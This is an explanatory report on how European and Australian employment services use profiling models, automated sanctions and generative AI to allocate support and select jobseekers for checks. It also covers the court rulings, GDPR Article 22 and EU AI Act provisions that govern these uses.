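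| What a client would gather from the letter | What happened |
|---|---|
| The caseworker wrote the reasons | The software filled in a template |
| The agency had weighed what the programme offers against the client's needs | The model estimated the chance of work and took no account of the programme |
| The four factors were the main ones in this client's case | Time unemployed came first in every letter |
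| Only the client's situation mattered | The boundaries also depended on budgets and targets for the number of participants |

Even "near" was ambiguous, because a client could take it to mean distance in kilometres.

The software used a method called LIME to rank the factors that came after time unemployed. LIME builds a much simpler model that approximates the neural network's predictions for similar clients, then measures how much each factor affects the simpler model's result. For a client with a 20% chance of work, it might find that age added 0.4 percentage points and education subtracted 0.3. The simpler model does not always match the neural network, and LIME can produce different explanations for the same prediction.

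A perfect ranking would still have misled some clients, because it explained only the estimated chance of work and not the final result. In the example, the 50-year-old's age lowered that chance, but the two weeks of unemployment outweighed it. If age appears on the list of factors, the client will conclude that it contributed to the agency's view that work was near.

Swedish law allows people to appeal against a decision that can be expected to affect them more than slightly. To argue an appeal, a client needs a fact or a line of reasoning to dispute. Berman compares the employment service's template with a model letter from Försäkringskassan, the Swedish social insurance agency, about a cut in disability compensation. That letter states how many hours a week the person has worked and for how long, and explains why this suggests a better capacity for work. The person could reply that the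 hours are wrong, or that the work was too much for her. The employment service, by contrast, named "unemployment duration" without giving a number of months, and "city of residence" without explaining whether living there helped or hurt the client's chances.

Listing factors without the client's recorded details also makes faulty records harder to find. Suppose Marta, the invented payroll clerk, received a letter with "occupation" on the list. She would have no reason to object, since her occupation does affect her chances. If the letter read "occupation: nursing assistant", she would see the mistake at once.

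Berman argues that better wording could fix much of the problem without a new model. In his suggested text, the agency names the three possible results and explains that it applies its current enrolment criteria, and the caseworker says she agrees. If the agency also moved time unemployed into the statistical model, it could give a single score, telling a client, for example, that her need for support was 4 out of 10 and that the programme was for people between 3 and 7. He also wants clients to be able to ask the system questions, such as whether moving to Stockholm would change the result.

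A simpler model would make the explanations more reliable. Denmark's employment service used a decision tree with five variables, small enough to print as a flowchart. Clients who were not confident of finding a job had an 83% predicted risk of staying unemployed, whatever their other answers. A Danish client could see which answer had decided the result, but would also know which answer to change next time. Poland's ministry had feared this kind of gaming. The Swedish tool would have been harder to game because it relied mostly on facts such as age and address. Berman leaves open how much the agency should reveal about the tool's boundaries.

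### Two versions of the same decision

A client who wants to challenge a decision also needs to know that her letter matches the agency's file. For many decisions by the Swedish employment service, the two might differ. On 25 June 2026 the parliamentary ombudsman (JO), Thomas Norling, very severely criticised the agency for producing two versions of the same decision. JO's *Arbetsförmedlingen får mycket allvarlig kritik för myndighetens arbetssätt att i vissa ärendetyper* (2026) followed an inspection in May 2025 and covers two of the agency's computer systems.

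In the older system, AIS, every decision had an internal version that the agency registered and another that it sent out, including decisions to refer clients to labour-market programmes or remove them. The two versions could differ in the address, the legal rules they cited, and what they said about conditions and compensation. The agency had worked this way since shortly before 2000.

The newer system, BÄR, was supposed to produce a single version. But when the agency reviewed an existing *nystartsjobb*, a type of subsidised job, the automatic decision was so inadequate that staff had to write another by hand. The agency sent both decisions, one setting a new end date for the subsidy and the other stating that the employer would no longer receive it.

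When people asked for a copy of a decision from AIS, the agency gave them the internal version and did not mention that another existed. It had not registered the version sent to clients and could not easily retrieve it. Printing a decision again could also change the address on it, and in some cases the outcome depended on the address.

The ombudsman had commented several times on the information about compensation that clients received when the agency referred them to programmes. He then discovered that he had been reading internal versions of the decisions, in which this information differed from what clients were told. The agency had never pointed this out. A researcher who had requested copies of decisions from AIS would have made the same mistake.

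The agency explained that, for employment subsidies, it had wanted to keep some details about the jobseeker from the employer. Apart from that, it gave no purpose for the second version, which resulted from the way AIS was built. The agency promised to start giving out the version it had sent, and planned to end the practice in BÄR by the end of January 2026 but could not give a date for AIS. Norling found a worrying pattern of the agency fitting its work to its computer systems instead of designing the systems to fit the law.

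The ombudsman's criticism probably does not apply to the letters Berman studied. The decision does not mention the assessment tool or Rusta och matcha. It covers programme referrals made in AIS, but Berman took his example from a training presentation with BÄR in its title, and the only BÄR decisions affected were those on *nystartsjobb*. The ombudsman also observed that the two versions usually had the same outcome and reasons. Berman found weaknesses in the text that clients received, so using a single version would not have removed them.

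### Allegations in the press and IMY's investigation

In autumn 2026 the newspaper Aftonbladet alleged that jobseekers did not learn that the assessment tool had profiled them, that the tool was inaccurate, that caseworkers did not know how it worked and that lawyers had resigned in protest, according to Kollega's *IMY granskar Arbetsförmedlingens AI-profilering* (2026). *IMY granskar Arbetsförmedlingens AI* (Lund, 2026) adds that Aftonbladet also alleged that the tool discriminated against jobseekers, and that lawyers and caseworkers inside the agency had criticised it. Neither Kollega's article nor Lund's includes a reply from the agency.

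Some of this fits the earlier evidence. Staff had already called the first version a black box, and one caseworker told evaluators that it was sometimes impossible to see what had decided the result. The old accuracy figure was also poor, though neither article gives one for the current version. If Aftonbladet is right about the resignations, they show that the disagreement inside the agency was serious, but not that the lawyers were right about the law.

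The first version's letters mentioned statistics, and the agency's website described the tool and listed the 26 types of information, so the claim that clients were not told needs qualifying. But a client who was turned down in a meeting and never asked for written reasons or looked at the web page could easily have known nothing about the tool.

Discrimination is the hardest allegation to judge from press reports. The tool profiles people by country of birth, disability, gender, age and education, among other things, which is a good reason to examine it. To show discrimination in its results, investigators would have to compare outcomes and mistakes across groups and establish whether a place on the programme is an advantage. Rambjer's study found that the first algorithm recommended programmes to immigrants more often than their job prospects justified, which favoured them if the programme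 helps but disadvantaged them if it wastes their time.

Sweden's data-protection authority, IMY, announced an investigation in November 2026, after tips from the public and reports in the media. It had already requested documents from the agency. It wants to establish:

- whether the agency's use of the system is lawful
- whether the system is necessary
- how it works
- whether it involves automated decision-making
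- whether the agency has told clients how it uses their personal data

Six IMY officials were due to spend a full day with agency staff on 24 November to go through how the tool works. By early December, IMY had apparently not published any findings.

Whether the decisions count as automated is likely to depend on what caseworkers can do in practice, because data-protection law has special rules for decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Under the first version, a caseworker formally made the decision but was instructed to follow the recommendation and had little chance of reversing a refusal. IMY will have to find out whether that is still the case.

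IMY has also recently examined a machine-learning model that Försäkringskassan, another Swedish welfare agency, used to select people for benefit-fraud investigations. Försäkringskassan suspended the model after scrutiny by journalists and IMY, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*. The employment service's assessment tool is instead used to help decide who gets support.

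### France Travail's model for choosing whom to check

France Travail, the French public employment service, has been testing a model to select people for investigation. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital-rights group, and Radio France's investigative unit revealed an internal document about it on 20 July 2026. The project is called "Ciblage du contrôle de la recherche d'emploi" (targeting of job-search checks). France Travail had presented it to its ethics committee in December 2025, according to Martin (2026), in *France Travail*.

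*France Travail utilise un algorithme IA pour repérer et contrôler les chômeurs* (Jonniaux, 2026) reports that the agency trained the model on 60,000 past checks. The model uses 26 variables. *France Travail veut utiliser l’IA pour choisir les demandeurs d’emploi à contrôler* (Olcina, 2026) lists several of them: the activities a client has declared, recent interviews, visibility to recruiters, education, use of the agency's services, earlier breaches and time since registration. The model uses the variables to label each client "suspect" or "non suspect", and the agency checks those labelled "suspect" first, but the model does not issue sanctions.

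Accounts differ on how far the project had got. The headline of Leclerc's *France Travail utilise désormais un algorithme pour noter chaque demandeur d'emploi* (2026) implies that the agency was already scoring every jobseeker. Olcina describes an experiment, and Clubic's *France Travail veut utiliser l'IA pour profiler des millions de demandeurs d'emploi* (2026) reports a test on 7,000 files. In the document, France Travail proposes to extend the model to other groups and have it send a monthly list of people to check. The figure of more than six million people scored each month is La Quadrature du Net's estimate of what this could lead to, based on the number of people registered.

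The government's target for 2027 is 1.5 million checks, or 125,000 a month, which would cover about 2% of six million people. The agency would therefore have to label very few people "suspect" or rank those it labelled to decide whom to check.

Olcina quotes no response from France Travail to the disclosure. The defence in the internal document is that the model removes preconceptions by proposing files using objective criteria. Advisers who choose whom to check may well have prejudices, and a model at least applies the same criteria to everyone. But a model trained on past checks can reproduce the judgements of the people who carried them out. If advisers checked one group more often, or were less willing to accept its excuses, that group will have more recorded breaches. Since earlier breaches are among the 26 variables, its members may then be more likely to be labelled "suspect" and checked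 again.

A faulty record can enter the model in the same way. If Marta were in France and her failed upload counted as a breach, it could raise her chance of being wrongly labelled "suspect" long after the original dispute. Making the model more accurate would not remove the breach from her file.

Olcina's account includes no error rates, which matter here because most clients probably meet their obligations. Suppose 10,000 out of 100,000 clients are breaking the rules, and the model labels 5,000 people "suspect", of whom 2,000 are breaking them. The model is then right four times as often as random selection, yet 3,000 of the people it labels have done nothing wrong. How much this harms them depends on the check that follows. A short look at the file may not affect an honest client at all, while a demand for proof of every application, under threat of losing benefit, takes time and causes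 worry.

France Travail could measure this. According to La Quadrature du Net, some of its checks are random and others target particular groups, such as cross-border workers. The random checks show how common breaches are among clients in general. If the agency ran the model on the randomly checked clients, it could count how many compliant clients the model would have labelled "suspect" and how many breaches the model would have missed.

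### Generative AI in French checks

On 30 June 2026, France Travail presented a second project to its AI ethics committee, which uses generative AI to help the staff who check whether people are looking for work. La Quadrature du Net published the presentation on 23 October with its own commentary, *France Travail expérimente une IA générative de contrôle* (2026). Bernard's *France Travail veut utiliser une IA pour surveiller les chômeurs* (2026) notes that the news site Mediapart also reported on the project.

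In the first stage, the system would read the file of a client already selected for a check. The file could include her administrative and personal situation, her work history and reports of her interviews with advisers. The system would then produce a structured summary with points for the adviser to look at, to help prepare the check's conclusions. It could not start a check or contact a client. The model disclosed in July would be one of the ways people are selected for checks.

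The purpose is to save time. France Travail expects the savings to help it carry out 1.5 million checks in 2027, 400,000 more than in 2026, with the same number of staff. If staff spend the same total time on checks, the average check will have to take about 27% less time.

By 2030, France Travail wants the "systematisation of checks". The presentation also refers to "continuous" checking and to detecting "weak signals". According to La Quadrature du Net, this means automating the whole process, from choosing people to carrying out the check. The quoted phrases suggest a large expansion, but they do not show how much of the work the agency intends to automate.

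**The campaigners' inferences.** La Quadrature du Net describes how such a system might work. The AI would monitor the data of everyone on the register, e-mail or text people questions of its own choosing, and ask for documents when something looked doubtful. It would then close the case or pass it to staff to consider a sanction. The group argues that a simple change to the system's instructions would be enough, though it acknowledges in a footnote that the AI might also need tools for sending messages or changing a database. Software of this kind exists, so the scenario is technically realistic, but the passages the group quotes do not show that France Travail has decided to build it.

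The group's economic argument is stronger. Staff time has limited the number of checks, and an agency that can check people almost for free has less reason to be selective. La Quadrature du Net points to the French family benefits office, where more than 27 million of 28.7 million checks are automated. But those checks mostly compare figures that different bodies already hold. Judging whether someone has looked hard enough for work is more difficult, because it may depend on an illness or on what jobs exist nearby.

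La Quadrature du Net also predicts that, even in the first stage, advisers will do little more than approve sanctions, but the presentation cannot confirm how they will behave. French advisers are supposed to weigh several indications together, and a good summary could help them find a medical certificate in a long file. A summary that omits the certificate could do a lot of harm, because an adviser with less time for each check is less likely to open the original file. France Travail could test this before 2027 by giving advisers the same files with and without summaries, some with a known omission, and comparing their decisions.

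Clients could catch some of these errors if the agency showed them the summary before the adviser reached a conclusion. So far, clients have had to learn about both projects from campaigners and journalists, about seven months after the ethics committee heard of the first and nearly four months after it heard of the second.

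## Court rulings and legislation

A client who learns that an agency has scored her, or stopped her benefit by computer, can challenge this by arguing that no law authorises the profiling, that a computer made a decision the law reserves for a person, that the agency has not explained the decision properly, or that the outcome discriminates. The wording of the law may be enough to show that nothing authorises the profiling, but to show discrimination she usually needs figures about other clients, which only the agency has.

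### Poland's ruling on who may write the rules

Poland's ombudsman, the Commissioner for Human Rights, challenged the law behind the country's three-profile system, arguing that it allowed the use of personal data without proper guarantees (*The Commissioner's application to the Constitutional Tribunal*). The Constitutional Tribunal's *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed* (2018) sets out its unanimous ruling of 6 June 2018.

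Poland's Constitutional Tribunal struck down one provision, Article 34a(3c) of the employment act, which left the labour minister to set the rules for profiling. Under the constitution, only a statute can oblige people to disclose personal information, and a statute must lay down how authorities collect it. The problem was therefore mainly that the minister had written the rules instead of parliament, which might have met the objection by copying the minister's questions into a statute.

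The Tribunal ruled against the ombudsman on another point, finding it constitutional that clients could not appeal separately against their profile. It discontinued the rest of the case, including the challenge to the minister's regulation. It did not decide whether the 24 questions invaded clients' privacy, and nobody had asked it whether the profiles were accurate.

The provision was due to lapse 12 months after the judgment's publication, and the government withdrew profiling in 2019 instead of giving it a new legal basis. The judgment set the deadline but may not have been the only reason for the withdrawal. Before the ruling, the data-protection authority, trade unions and civil-society groups had raised concerns, and the ministry had announced plans to change the system, as HIIG reported.

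### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began to apply less than two weeks before the Polish judgment. It requires a legal basis for any use of personal data, and Article 22 adds a rule about automated decisions. People have the right not to be subject to a decision if it meets both of these conditions:

- it rests solely on automated processing, which includes profiling
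- it has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, treats this as a ban that applies whether or not anyone complains. There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law permits it and provides suitable safeguards, or the person has given explicit consent. Consent is a poor basis for an employment service because clients can be penalised for refusing it. In Poland, some clients who refused lost their health care. An agency will therefore normally need a law that permits the decision. The safeguards must let the client ask for a person to intervene, give her view and contest the decision.

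On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice made it much harder for agencies to argue that a caseworker's signature takes a decision outside Article 22 because the decision no longer rests "solely" on automated processing. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sells the score to banks. The banks made the final decision, but in almost all cases a poor score led them to refuse the loan.

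The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if another party "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

An employment service usually both calculates the score and makes the decision, so it has less excuse for not knowing how the score works. But the Austrian courts had to decide whether the SCHUFA test applied when a computer produced the score and a caseworker in the same agency made the decision.

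The test could still change. The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, but Austria's data-protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), expected negotiations to last at least two to three years.

### Five years of litigation over AMAS

AMAS was the Austrian system that would have sorted clients into three groups by their predicted chances of work. The data-protection authority sent the employment service, AMS, a list of questions on 10 March 2020. AMS replied on 11 August, and the authority banned the system five days later, according to a ministerial answer published by the Austrian Parliament (2021). The ban was to take effect on 1 January 2021, the day AMS planned to make AMAS compulsory for its advisers, unless a suitable legal basis existed by then. The case then went through three court decisions:

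| Date and body | Did the law authorise AMAS? | Did the adviser's role keep it outside Article 22? |
|---|---|---|
| 16 August 2020, data-protection authority | No | No |
| 18 December 2020, Federal Administrative Court | Yes | Yes, because advisers had the final say |
| 21 December 2023, Supreme Administrative Court | Yes | A final say is not enough; the lower court must establish how advisers would use the score |
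| 1 September 2025, Federal Administrative Court | Ban annulled | Yes, because advisers had a real influence on the result |

The Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof) judgment *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023) sets out the reasons for the first three decisions. The data-protection authority thought that profiling created new information about a client, so the law had to mention it expressly. It accepted that advisers would make the final decision, but said that only internal guidelines provided for this, and that these did not bind AMS and nobody outside it could enforce them.

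The Federal Administrative Court disagreed on both points in 2020. It reasoned that any assessment of someone's prospects, whether by a person or a program, gives some facts more weight than others. The authority had warned that advisers with little time might simply adopt the score. The court treated this as a question about how AMS supervised its staff, which the court did not have to decide.

**Legal basis.** The Supreme Administrative Court waited for the SCHUFA ruling and gave its own judgment two weeks later. It agreed that AMS had a legal basis. Parliament does not have to name each way of processing data, provided that it describes the agency's task clearly enough. The Austrian employment act also lists the kinds of data AMS may use and lets AMS use them only as far as its tasks require. The GDPR requires a substantial public interest for processing health data, and the court held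 that getting people into work is one. It noted that AMAS used only health problems that restricted the work a person could do.

The court also exempted AMAS from a stricter Austrian rule, which requires specific legislation before a state authority may interfere with data-protection rights. Its reason was that counselling is a service, not an exercise of state power. Clients have no enforceable right to the measures in their support plan, and no sanction can follow directly from the plan. The court did class decisions on unemployment benefit as an exercise of state power, so the exemption would be hard to apply to software that decides whether somebody keeps a benefit.

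The court sent the case back on Article 22 because the lower court had not established what advisers would consider besides the score, or how much weight they would give it. The advisers' final say could not settle the matter for AMS, since the bank in the SCHUFA case had also had the final say. Training and guidelines might show that advisers would consider other factors, but the score could still decide a jobseeker's group.

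The Supreme Administrative Court found nothing in the employment act that met the GDPR's exception for decisions permitted by law, but it left the lower court to check for another legal basis. AMS would therefore probably lose if the score was decisive.

In 2025 the lower court found that the score was not decisive, and it saw no indication that advisers would treat it as decisive. Advisers would always interview the client first, and the software could not overwrite a value that an adviser had corrected. Each regional office had someone who could check a doubtful score, and AMS monitored how often advisers made changes. The court described the advisers' involvement as "not merely formal, but rather substantive in nature", as translated in PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*.

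These safeguards are better than those Polish or Swedish caseworkers had. But the court was judging a system that had been piloted and never became compulsory, so it could not know how advisers would act after two years of using it in ten-minute meetings. The authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt an algorithm's recommendation, and the Polish acceptance rates support that concern. An agency with the same written rules could still fail the test if its records showed that advisers did not use them.

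The ban had also covered storing the data, so AMS deleted everything connected with AMAS in autumn 2020 and lost about €2.5 million of work. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) concludes that the ruling supports the "continued use" of AMAS, but the system no longer existed when the court ruled. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the head of AMS, Johannes Kopf, said it would not revive AMAS. The court allowed no further ordinary appeal, and there is no public sign that the authority has attempted an extraordinary one, which it could still do.

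### How the test applies to other tools

Polish staff almost always accepted the suggested profile, a pattern much like the bank's near-automatic refusals. This does not prove that they relied on the profile, but the agency would have to explain why they so rarely rejected it. A court would want to know whether caseworkers saw other information, had time to use it and could depart from the profile without special permission. Sweden's first assessment tool would have been difficult to defend on the last point, and the Swedish data-protection authority is now examining whether the current tool involves automated decisions.

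The score must also affect the client significantly. The Polish profiles probably did, because they limited the help people could request. The order in which the Flemish service calls clients may not affect them enough, unless those at the end of the list are never called.

A ranked list of vacancies will usually fall outside Article 22 if the client can ignore it and search for other jobs. Her position changes if the agency automatically turns the first vacancy into a referral, because she then has to apply or risk her benefit, and that duty was imposed automatically.

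The GDPR's rules on automated decisions are more likely to cover lists of candidates. Its introductory text gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of such a decision. If an analyst looks only at the first 20 names on a list, everyone ranked lower is in practice rejected automatically. Missing out on one vacancy might not count as a significant effect, but being ranked too low for every vacancy over several months could.

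The "suspect" label in France Travail's proposed model would largely determine who gets checked, so the harder question is whether a check affects a person enough to meet the legal threshold. A quick look at the person's file probably does not. Demanding months of evidence might, and suspending payments during the check almost certainly would. Any sanction an adviser later imposes is a separate decision, and a court would have to ask how strongly the adviser relied on the label.

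Article 22 can apply to a fixed rule that stops a payment, even if the software predicts nothing. In the invented example of Marta, the payroll clerk, software withdrew her benefit without human involvement, and the loss was clear. The agency needs a law that permits the automatic decision and lets her contest it before a person. Her case is legally easier than AMAS, although the technology is much simpler.

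The academic article *When is a decision automated?* argues that legal definitions fit poorly with systems that assist officials instead of replacing them. It proposes classifying systems by the rights they put at stake.

### Explanations and discrimination

When Article 22 applies, a client can ask for meaningful information about the logic of the decision and how it affects her. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled in the Dun & Bradstreet case that a company cannot refuse such a request simply by invoking trade secrets, according to *Algorithmic Discrimination in Recruiting* (2026). That would help a client of an agency like Barcelona Activa, whose software supplier did not disclose how its platform ranked people.

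However, the client has to point to an actual decision. In one case, a man asked a credit agency to explain his score, which a mail-order company had looked up in April 2019. The lower court thought it was enough that the company might have relied on the score. On 11 June 2026, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), overturned that judgment because nobody had established that the score had led to a particular decision about him.

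A client whom an agency has placed in a group can meet this requirement fairly easily, but a jobseeker whom a filter has removed from a search may not know the vacancy existed. She can still use the GDPR's general rights to see her personal data and have mistakes corrected, since these rights apply whether or not there was an automated decision. Marta could use them to have "nursing assistant" removed from her file, provided she thought to check it.

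Discrimination law prohibits an agency from treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, or from applying a neutral rule that puts one group at a disadvantage without good reason. Digital Watch's *Discriminatory employment algorithm towards women and disabled* reported that early critics called AMAS "very likely illegal" on this ground because it gave women and disabled people lower scores. Kopf replied that the system did not breach Article 22, but this does not answer the charge, because a score can discriminate even when an adviser has a genuine final say over it.

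The litigation concerned data protection, so it did not settle whether the lower score discriminated against women. A woman bringing a discrimination claim would also have had to show that the score harmed her, since it could get her either more help or less. PPC Land reports that people in the lowest group would have kept access to 90–95% of support measures but not to expensive specialist training. Being placed in that group could therefore have harmed a client who wanted that training.

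### What the EU AI Act adds

The GDPR protects people once an agency uses their data. The EU's AI Act also regulates how a system is built and tested, and puts its heaviest duties on uses it classes as high-risk. Two entries in the Act's list matter most to employment services:

- **Recruitment and selection:** AI that targets job advertisements, filters applications or evaluates candidates.
- **Public benefits and services:** AI that public authorities use to judge whether people are eligible for essential assistance, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim it.

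A tool that shortlists candidates for employers fits the first entry well, and a model that recommends cutting someone's unemployment benefit fits the second. Profiling jobseekers to allocate support is a less certain fit, because a court would have to decide whether a place on a job-search course is an "essential" service. It is also arguable whether a model that selects people for checks is covered, since it informs a judgement about eligibility but does not make it.

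The Act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only prepare material for a human assessment. An agency could try to claim this exemption for a tool that gives caseworkers a "second opinion". But the exemption does not cover AI that profiles individuals, so a listed system that scores clients remains high-risk.

The provider is whoever develops the system and puts it into service under its own name. It must manage the system's risks, check the quality of the training data, document how the system works, test its accuracy, and design it to keep logs and allow human oversight. The agency using the system must follow the instructions, assign competent staff to supervise it, monitor its operation, keep the logs, and tell people that it is using the system in decisions about them. A public body must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before first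 using the system. An employment service that builds its own model has both sets of duties.

The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them. Unlike Article 22, this right does not require the decision to be solely automated. A client could ask what part her score played even if her caseworker had considered it carefully before deciding.

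The high-risk duties for these uses do not yet help clients. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus moved them to 2 December 2027. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the amendment had taken effect (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). France Travail therefore has most of 2027 to expand its checks. In Austria, the Datenschutzbehörde (2026) wrote to public bodies about how the Act and the GDPR fit together, and observed that budget cuts were already leading them to use more AI.

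A purely rule-based sanction system probably does not count as AI under the EU's AI Act. The Act's definition requires a system to infer how to produce its outputs, and its introductory text excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. An example is a rule to notify the sanctions unit if a jobseeker has not submitted a report by the 14th. The steps from demerit to cancellation in Australia's framework would also be such rules if a European country copied them.

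AMAS would be harder to classify. Its weights came from past clients' records, but once they were fixed, a clerk could have added them up. Kopf contrasted AMAS's regression calculations with the AI he would probably use today, but the legal definition does not depend on what an agency calls its software. A court might see the use of past records as inference.

Because of this boundary, a model that suggests which clients to help first may have to meet a long list of requirements, while a simple program that stops their benefits does not have to meet any of them. The Swedish and Australian investigations found that such a program's errors can be just as damaging.

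### Which harms the law reaches

The legal protections differ in how well they deal with a wrong prediction, a faulty record and a strict rule correctly applied:

| Protection | Wrong prediction | Faulty record | Strict rule correctly applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis for using data | Can stop the profiling, however accurate it is | Does not correct the record | Little help if a statute contains the rule |
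| Article 22 | Applies if the score is decisive and the effect significant | Gives the client a person who can look at her evidence | Gives her a person, who may have to apply the same rule |
| Access to and correction of data | Helps only if an input is wrong | Deals with the problem directly | No help |
| Discrimination law | Applies if the harm falls on a protected group without good reason | Applies in the same circumstances | Can reach a rule that puts such a group at an unjustified disadvantage |
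| AI Act, from December 2027 | Requires testing and oversight of high-risk systems | Helps through data checks and logs | Probably no help if the software only applies fixed rules |

Marta could use Article 22 to get a person to read her confirmation e-mail, which would show that the record was wrong. If she had instead applied one day late, and the law prescribed fourteen days' loss of benefit for any late application, the official reviewing her case would confirm the penalty. In the ombudsman's 2016 case, people at the Swedish sanctions unit decided to keep the June suspension, and a right to human involvement would not have changed their view of the rules.

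Legislatures and courts can soften a mandatory sanction rule by changing it or giving officials discretion. Australia's parliament gave officials discretion by replacing "must" with "may" in the law, but they failed to use it for more than two years. In November 2019, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court allowed cuts of up to 30% in minimum income benefits for people who broke the conditions, but rejected the larger cuts then in the law. It also required that officials be able to exempt people in exceptional hardship. The ruling was based on the right to a minimum standard of living, so it did not depend on whether a person or a computer had applied the rule.
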